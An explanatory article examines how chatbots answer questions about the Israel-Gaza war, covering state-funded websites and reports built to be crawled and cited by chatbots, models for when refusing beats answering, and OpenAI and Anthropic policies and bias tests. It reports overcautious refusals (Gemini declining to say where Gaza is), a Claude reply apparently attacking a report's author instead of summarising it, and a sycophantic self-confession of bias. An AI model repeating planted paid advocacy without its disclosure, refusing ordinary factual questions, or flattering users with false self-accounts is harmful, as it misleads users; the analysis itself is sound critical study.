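Refusing would have avoided that. But people who get no number from a chatbot may get one from the news in their own language, and Arabic and Hebrew media also report the war differently. A chatbot poses a particular danger because its readers have no reason to expect a slant. Newspaper readers usually know whose paper they are reading, but someone who asks ChatGPT in Hebrew is unlikely to know that it answers differently in Arabic.

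### Paying to influence the answers

Governments have also begun paying to influence what chatbots find. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, has a $46.5 million contract linked to Israel's international communications. IBTimes UK's *Israel Pays Trump's Ex-Campaign Chief $46.5M to Shape What ChatGPT Says* reports this based on American lobbying disclosures and earlier articles by Axios and Drop Site News.

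American law requires firms that do such work for foreign governments to disclose it. Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026), an article fiercely critical of Israel, quotes the firm's statement of work as including "Deployment of websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) also quotes the phrase about GPT framing from the filings. Israel and the firm call the work public diplomacy and digital communications. Neither has publicly defined the phrase or described the work as manipulating AI.

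Headlines that put the price of influencing chatbots at $46.5 million probably overstate it. Greatreporter lists the firm's other duties, which include at least 100 original pieces of creative material a month, 5,000 variants of them, and advertising seen at least 50 million times a month. The requirement most relevant to chatbots is at least 20 new web pages a month.

Drop Site traced ten websites to the firm. The sites defend Israel's conduct in Gaza and promote military cooperation with the United States, according to *Israel funded $46.5M campaign to influence AI responses on Gaza war* (Gökmen, 2026), a report for the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Most have only a few hundred visitors a month. But Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models, collected pages from them 912 times between January and June 2026, including 376 times in May, according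 to Siasat's *Israel is paying millions to influence what AI tells you about Gaza*.

Some evidence suggests that the sites reach users. When Drop Site asked Perplexity whether it was good for the United States to increase military ties with Israel, Perplexity replied "Yes" and gave one of the sites as its top source. Copilot also cited sites from the network. These tests show that the method can work, but they don't measure how often it changes an answer.

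A second project used a think tank, the Israel-backed Hanover Institute, which released 124 reports in nine days on subjects such as Gaza, antisemitism and genocide. The institute used technology designed to get chatbots to cite its material, according to *124 reports in nine days*, a Ynet article by Wullman (2026). YAC News says that the reports were largely written by AI and that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited them. Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026) bases its account of Israel's campaign on documents examined by Politico, so several newsrooms have looked into this independently.

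Russia has worked on a far larger scale. Its Pravda network of about 150 websites published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, according to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that in May 2025 leading chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24 per cent of the time, a figure that includes prompts they did not answer. NPR tested false stories from three countries, including Iran, which backs Hamas.

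The Israeli sites are harder to filter out than Russia's because they rely more on opinion and disputed claims than on plain fabrication. Hervé Letoqueux, who runs Check First, a company that investigates disinformation, told Drop Site that the sites could do "damage control" on questions such as whether Israel is committing genocide, because a chatbot can repeat their claims as one side of the debate. A fair answer to that question should include Israel's position, but readers should know when the source is an advocate paid by Israel. Each of the ten sites carries a notice that it is distributed on behalf of the State of Israel, and chatbots usually leave out this notice when they cite the sites.

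Sending users to a search engine helps here because those who click through to the site can read the notice. Refusing also keeps paid material out of the chatbot's reply. Neither is much of a reason to refuse questions about settled facts, such as where Gaza is, because these campaigns are mainly about who is right and what happened in disputed incidents.

### When refusing is the better choice

A simple calculation can compare answering with refusing. Let *B* be the benefit of a right answer, *H* the harm of a wrong one and *p* the chance that the chatbot is wrong. On average, answering is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. If a refusal is worth nothing, refusing is better when that amount is negative, or when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *H*).

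Suppose a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. A chatbot should then refuse if more than 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of its answers would be wrong. This means that a chatbot that would be right 75 per cent of the time should still refuse.

The rule gives different results for questions with different error rates (the rates here are invented). If a chatbot gets "Where is Gaza?" wrong 1 per cent of the time, answering is worth 0.99*B* − 0.04*B*, or 0.95*B*. Refusing would be better only if a wrong answer were more than 99 times as harmful as a right one was helpful. If the chatbot gets today's death toll wrong 30 per cent of the time, answering is worth 0.7*B* − 1.2*B*, or −0.5*B*, so it should refuse.

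This assumes that refused users give up. If they look elsewhere, the value of refusing depends on what they find. Suppose they all turn to a social media account that is wrong half the time. Refusing is then worth 0.5*B* − 2*B* = −1.5*B*, which is worse than the −0.5*B* from a chatbot that is wrong 30 per cent of the time. When refusing is worth *R*, the threshold becomes (*B* − *R*)/(*B* + *H*).

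| What refused users do (invented figures, *H* = 4*B*) | Value of refusing | Refuse if the chatbot's error rate is above | Today's death toll, 30% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give up | 0 | 20% | Refuse |
| Half give up, half use a source that is wrong 50% of the time | −0.75*B* | 35% | Answer |
| All use a source that is wrong 50% of the time | −1.5*B* | 50% | Answer |
| All use a source that is wrong 5% of the time | 0.75*B* | 5% | Refuse |

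The 1 per cent figure for the location of Gaza is below every threshold in the table. For the death toll, whether a chatbot should answer depends on what people do after a refusal. Google's deflections in 2023 were easier to defend if most users followed them to a reliable news agency than if most went back to social media.

The same calculation works for NewsGuard's audits if a debunk counts as a right answer and a repeated falsehood counts as a wrong one. For every 100 prompts, the chatbots scored 51*B* − 18*H* in August 2024 and 65*B* − 35*H* in August 2025. The later chatbots, which answered more often, did better only if the harm of a falsehood is less than about 0.8 times the benefit of a right answer. Most people would probably put the harm higher, so this comparison favours refusing. But the July 2025 chatbots, at 75*B* − 20*H*, did better than those of August 2024 unless the harm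 of a falsehood is more than 12 times the benefit of a right answer.

The model leaves out the harm a refusal can itself do, for example when a Palestinian or an Israeli reads it as a denial of their country. Including that harm raises the threshold. The model also leaves out the size of errors. A death toll that is a week old is usually much less harmful than one that omits three quarters of the dead, as Bard's did.

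*B* and *H* also differ between people who ask the same question, and the chatbot often can't tell who is asking. A wrong answer about which crossing is open could get an aid worker killed, while a student writing about the crossings might only lose a mark.

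## What developers can do instead of refusing the whole topic

Instead of refusing the whole topic, a developer could have the chatbot answer questions of fact and decline only requests for a verdict. The chatbot could also attribute each contested label to the governments and organisations that use or reject it, or present the main positions in terms their own supporters would accept. Another option is to answer from sources, give their dates, and state what is uncertain. A developer can combine these policies, but they fail on different questions, which is easiest to see by testing them all on the same set.

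### Four questions under five policies

| Policy | Where is Gaza? | How many have died? | Is Hamas a terrorist group? | Has Israel committed genocide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | No answer | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Facts but no verdicts | On the Mediterranean, between Israel and Egypt | A number | What Hamas did on 7 October, perhaps who lists it | Declines, perhaps after mentioning the court case |
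| Attributed labels | The same | A number and who counted | Who uses the label and who does not | Who makes the charge and who denies it |
| Main positions | The same | A number and the arguments about it | The case for the label and the case against | The accusers' arguments and the replies |
| Dated sources | The same | A number, its date and source, and any conflicting count | The lists, with dates | The state of the court case and inquiries on a given day |

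The four alternatives give the same answer about Gaza's location but differ on the death toll. In April 2026, *„Můj život se proměnil v horskou dráhu“* (Borger, 2026) put the number of Palestinians killed in Gaza at more than 75,000. Two months later, ABC Color put it close to 73,000. A running total should not normally fall, so the articles probably used different counts. A chatbot instructed only to give facts might repeat whichever figure it found first. Adding the date would not be enough, because readers would naturally trust the lower figure as the more recent one.

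A better reply would give both figures, say who counted the deaths and explain what each count includes, if the chatbot can find that out. It would also mention the roughly 1,200 people killed in the attack on 7 October, since the question did not specify a side. Even naming the source can cause offence. Many Palestinians would think the phrase "Hamas-run" casts doubt on the deaths, and many Israelis would object if the chatbot didn't say that one of the warring parties had supplied the number.

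A rule against verdicts leaves the developer to decide whether calling Hamas "terrorist" counts as a verdict. A strict developer would have the chatbot decline to answer, as Bard did. Attribution avoids that problem, because the chatbot can report which governments list Hamas as a terrorist organization and which do not. A chatbot that presents the main positions would go further, explaining that supporters of the label point to the deliberate killing of civilians, and that opponents say Hamas also governed a territory or call its violence resistance to occupation. Some Israelis would be appalled to see the opponents' case made in its strongest form a few lines below an account of the massacre.

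### The genocide question

The question about genocide is the hardest, because genocide is a legally defined crime and, for many people who ask about it, also a moral verdict. A chatbot that only declined to judge could leave out South Africa's case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, as ChatGPT did in 2024.

Attributing claims tells the user more than refusing to discuss them. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories, wrote in March 2026 that Israel's actions "meet the threshold for genocide". In JNS's *UN Watch accuses Albanese of distorting international law*, Dina Rovner, UN Watch's legal adviser, argued that Albanese had offered no new evidence of genocidal intent, which is an essential element of the crime. UN Watch monitors the UN and often defends Israel there. The Israeli organisation B'Tselem has also accused Israel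 of genocide, which Israel denies.

But a list of names can mislead a reader who does not know how much authority each one has. Albanese, as Borger explains, is one of more than 40 special rapporteurs, who are unpaid experts, and her conclusion is her own. A court's judgment carries much more legal weight, and an interim order differs from a final judgment. Grok blurred these differences when it cited the International Court of Justice for its claim that Israel was committing genocide, although the court had not ruled that it was.

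A chatbot that presents the main positions would also explain what the two sides disagree about. Albanese describes torture as a structural feature of the genocide. Rovner replies that this claim relies on theories that stretch the legal definition of torture, and that Hamas is the party with openly declared genocidal intent. A user who reads both learns that much of the dispute is about intent and definitions, which they would not learn from a list of who says yes and who says no.

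In July 2025 Gemini told a user that no international court had issued a final ruling. A chatbot answering the same question now should check whether that is still true, and look up the latest conclusions of the UN's commission of inquiry and any relevant proceedings at the International Criminal Court. If it can't search, it should give the date when its information ends, because a court may have ruled since then.

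### The complaint each policy invites

Refusing only verdicts invites the complaint that the chatbot stops answering at the most important moment. It also gives the developer a lot of hidden power, because the developer decides which questions are factual and which call for a verdict, and users see only the result.

Critics can object that attribution treats every statement as just another claim. If a chatbot writes that "Israel says" Hamas killed civilians on 7 October, it casts doubt on an established fact. Supporters of Albanese make the same objection when a chatbot calls her legal conclusions "claims". The developer also has to choose whom to cite, and quoting only governments would leave out most Palestinian and Israeli civil society.

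A chatbot that presents the main positions can be accused of false balance. OpenAI has tried to address this by telling its models to give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. That works for questions like the shape of the Earth, but for this conflict the weight given to each position depends on whose acceptance counts, and Western governments, the UN General Assembly and legal scholars may disagree.

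Answers that cite sources with dates draw fewer complaints of bias, but they are longer and easy to mistake for hedging. Chatbots are also bad at citing sources. Sourcing problems were the most common serious fault in the broadcasters' 2025 study. A wrong citation with a precise date may mislead people more than a vague answer would.

The most sensible approach is probably to set a different policy for each type of question. The chatbot would state settled facts plainly, give changing facts with a date and source, and say who uses contested labels. When asked for a verdict, it would report any legal findings and present the main positions without choosing one. Some users would still be dissatisfied, particularly those who want the chatbot to condemn someone, but they would get far more than a refusal gives them and could see what they disagree with.

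### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new version is organised around five values, including honesty and transparency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style but kept objectivity as one of its firmer defaults. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

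In an example from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good reply explains what supporters and critics of the decision say, while the bad one adopts a Democratic slant without saying so. The same rule would presumably apply to a user who had mentioned attending a pro-Palestinian march or serving in the Israeli army. thezvi quotes this example in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a newsletter post comparing the new version with the old, and judges the two versions "philosophically and practically similar".

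The earlier version is therefore still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's thinking, though its wording may have changed. In the October 2025 text, OpenAI (2025) forbids the model from steering users towards its own agenda, and lists "refusal to engage with controversial topics" as one way of steering. This is striking because companies usually present refusal as a way to avoid influencing people. In another example, about American school test scores by ethnic group, the good reply gives the figures with some context, while a bare refusal counts as a violation, with the note "Unwilling to discuss facts".

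Under the 2025 text, the model should also rely on evidence from reliable sources when it answers factual questions. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should usually give the relevant laws and views without taking a stance. Fundamental violations of human rights are an exception, so if a user asks "Is genocide justified?", the model should clearly answer that it is wrong.

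This exception doesn't settle whether Israel has committed genocide, because almost nobody in that dispute argues that genocide is acceptable. It is more relevant to whether Palestinians or Israelis deserve justice. If developers let a model state plainly that slavery is wrong, they have little reason to make it treat either people's basic rights as a matter of perspective.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also counts some refusals as bias. It scores replies on five types of bias, including "political refusals", in which the model declines a political question without a valid justification under the Model Spec, and coverage that emphasises one legitimate viewpoint and omits others. The definition of political refusals is somewhat circular, because OpenAI writes the Model Spec. If it added a rule against discussing Gaza, refusals about Gaza would no longer count as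 bias.

A written rule is also weak evidence of what a chatbot does. CNA reports that OpenAI said in October that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. Other changes can also work against the rule. On the same day, OpenAI updated the free version of ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering replies, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Less flattery may help on this subject, but a shorter answer about a death toll has less room for the date, the source and a conflicting count.

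### How Anthropic tests for even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar aims. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, avoid volunteering political opinions and, when asked, make the best case for most viewpoints. Each side should be able to recognise and support Claude's description of its views. Businesses that use Claude through the API do not have to follow these aims, so an app built on Claude could still refuse the whole topic.

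Anthropic tested this with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with the two prompts in each pair written from opposing points of view. For example, one might be a request for an essay defending a Republican health policy and the other a request for an essay defending a Democratic one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures. *Even-handedness* is whether the tested model engaged helpfully with both prompts, in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. *Opposing perspectives* is whether it acknowledged counterarguments, and *refusals* is whether it declined to help.

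Anthropic counts refusals separately, so frequent refusals show up even when a chatbot's bias score is good. A chatbot that refused every prompt would presumably also score badly on even-handedness, because it would help neither side.

The even-handedness scores were 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Llama also refused most often, at 9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.1, 3 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and close to zero for Grok.

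Anthropic has an obvious interest in the results, and one of its models both took the test and graded it. When Anthropic used GPT-5 as a second grader, the two models agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. This suggests the grading is consistent, but both models could miss the same problems. The test conditions also differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

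Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of replies as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. This matters for the Israeli-Palestinian conflict because a chatbot could pass after writing a full essay for one side and a polite paragraph about complexity for the other. ChatGPT's critics objected to roughly that combination in October 2023.

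The test also covered mainly American politics, and Anthropic says it did not assess how the models handle politics elsewhere, so the scores are no guide to how Claude or any other model answers questions about Gaza. All six models are at least a year old.

The scores for Google, xAI and Meta show how one model from each company behaved, not what the company intended. Google has explained its handling of this conflict mainly in statements to reporters, such as the one about "temporary guardrails" in 2023. A model can do better or worse on tests than its company's written rules suggest. Gemini had the highest even-handedness score here, although in early 2024 it had refused to say where Gaza was.

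### When a temporary refusal could be justified

Suppose an explosion kills people in a crowded market, in Gaza or in Israel, and within an hour each side has blamed the other. A company tests its chatbot and finds that it confidently names a different culprit depending on how the user words the question. The company could reasonably stop the chatbot from saying who was responsible until it fixes the problem.

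In the first hours after an attack on a market, the chatbot is likely to be wrong, but so are the posts that people would read instead. The best reply is usually "Reports conflict, and nobody has established who did it", with links to news agencies. Developers should make the chatbot refuse only if it can't reliably give that reply, and only on the questions it gets wrong. People could still ask where the market is, what happened in earlier attacks and how to donate blood.

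Four conditions would help keep such a refusal honest. The first is a *published scope*. For example, the company could announce that its chatbot will answer all questions about the conflict except who caused the explosion and how many people died. One objection is that publishing the limits helps people get around them, as some users in India got past Gemini's election block by misspelling names. That is a serious worry when a filter blocks instructions for making a weapon, but much less so here, because a user who gets around the filter mostly risks getting a bad answer.

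The second condition is an *end date*. The rule should expire automatically after, say, 48 hours unless someone at the company renews it and publishes the reason. The company may need to renew it several times if the facts are still unclear, but it would have to decide to do so each time, so the rule would not stay in place just because nobody had thought to remove it. Google called its guardrails temporary in October 2023 and does not appear to have announced when they ended.

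The third is the *true reason*. If the chatbot's answers about the explosion are unreliable, it should say so rather than pretend it cannot understand the question. OpenAI's 2025 rules give an unrelated example in which a developer has told the model to use only metric units and a user asks how far away the Sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers a flat refusal unhelpful and an unexplained answer in kilometres misleading.

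Those rules contain an exception. If a developer marks an instruction as confidential, the model may keep it hidden, and should neither confirm nor deny that it exists. A company could use this to conceal a block on the topic without breaking the rules. For a temporary refusal to be honest, the company must not mark the instruction as confidential. It must also publish the reason itself, because chatbots often give false explanations for their refusals.

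The last condition is *paired-prompt tests before release*. The company should ask the same questions with Israelis and Palestinians swapped, in Arabic, Hebrew and English, and through the app people use. It should also test questions the rule is meant to allow, including some about Palestine, Texas. If it tries 300 of these and the filter blocks none, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the filter would block no more than 1 per cent of similar questions. Software can run a test of this size quickly, so a tight schedule is little excuse for skipping it.

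### Claude and the Albanese report

Companies that answer still get complaints. On 26 October 2026 Albanese published "Truth under the rubble: media in the time of genocide", a report that accuses Israel of killing Palestinian journalists and restricting the press, and "influential international media" of helping to legitimise atrocities. Albanese alleged that the New York Times downplayed Israel's responsibility in 65 per cent of relevant headlines, a figure taken from an activist group. Tress (2026) reports in *‘Offers no proof’* that the newspaper called the allegations baseless, misleading and biased, and said she had no legitimate evidence of such a pattern.

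John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat who founded the policy journal Pearls and Irritations, asked Claude to summarise Albanese's report. The journalist Jonathan Cook wrote in his newsletter that Claude began a "character assassination" of Albanese instead of providing a summary. Cook is a fierce critic of Israel and of the mainstream press, so he is hardly a neutral witness, and how unfair the reply was depends on its exact wording. But if his description is right, Claude failed at a simple task, since Menadue had asked only what the report contained.

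A developer might defend mentioning the controversy. The United States has imposed sanctions on Albanese, and in February 2026 the French and German foreign ministers called on her to resign over a speech in which she referred to a "common enemy" of humanity. But that background needs attribution too. She replied that she had meant the system that enabled genocide in Palestine and had never called Israel humanity's enemy, according to the Slovenian site 24ur's *Govorila 'skupnemu sovražniku', Pariz in Berlin zahtevata njen odstop*. A fair note would have to include her reply as well as the ministers' criticism, and it could easily be longer than the summary.

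The best reply would have summarised the report, attributing its findings to Albanese, and then given the main objections to them. The New York Times's response to the headline figure would help a reader judge the report more than a list of her critics would. Some people would still have been annoyed. The *Francesca Albanese Media Report* (2026) by HonestReporting, a group that monitors the press for bias against Israel, dismisses her report as "a regurgitation of activist propaganda". People who agree would probably object to a chatbot that passed on her findings without a warning at the top.

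When Menadue challenged Claude, it appeared to confess that its training on Western media and American government framing had given it a structural bias about Israel and Palestine. It advised him to treat its first answers on such subjects with caution. Cook reports that this apparent self-reflection impressed several people.

He was not. He argues persuasively that Claude has no self to reflect on and that the confession came from sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Menadue had made it clear that he thought the first answer was biased, and Claude gave a fluent explanation that matched his view.

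But Cook then relies on the confession himself. He writes that Claude "admits" its training is skewed towards Western establishment sources, and he quotes Gemini as an authority on how Chinese companies train their models. If a chatbot's honest-sounding account of itself is flattery, he can't also use it as evidence when it suits his argument. Claude has no record of its training to consult. Its training text may well lean towards Western sources, as Palestinian campaigners suggested in 2023, but the evidence would have to come from the data or from systematic tests.

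Claude told Menadue that he would get the same response if he started again, and anyone can check that part of its confession by opening a new conversation. A critic could also ask Claude several times to summarise both Albanese's report and UN Watch's analysis of her work, and count how often each summary begins by attacking whoever wrote the document. To test the confession itself, a user could accuse Claude of repeating Palestinian propaganda and see whether it confesses to that too.
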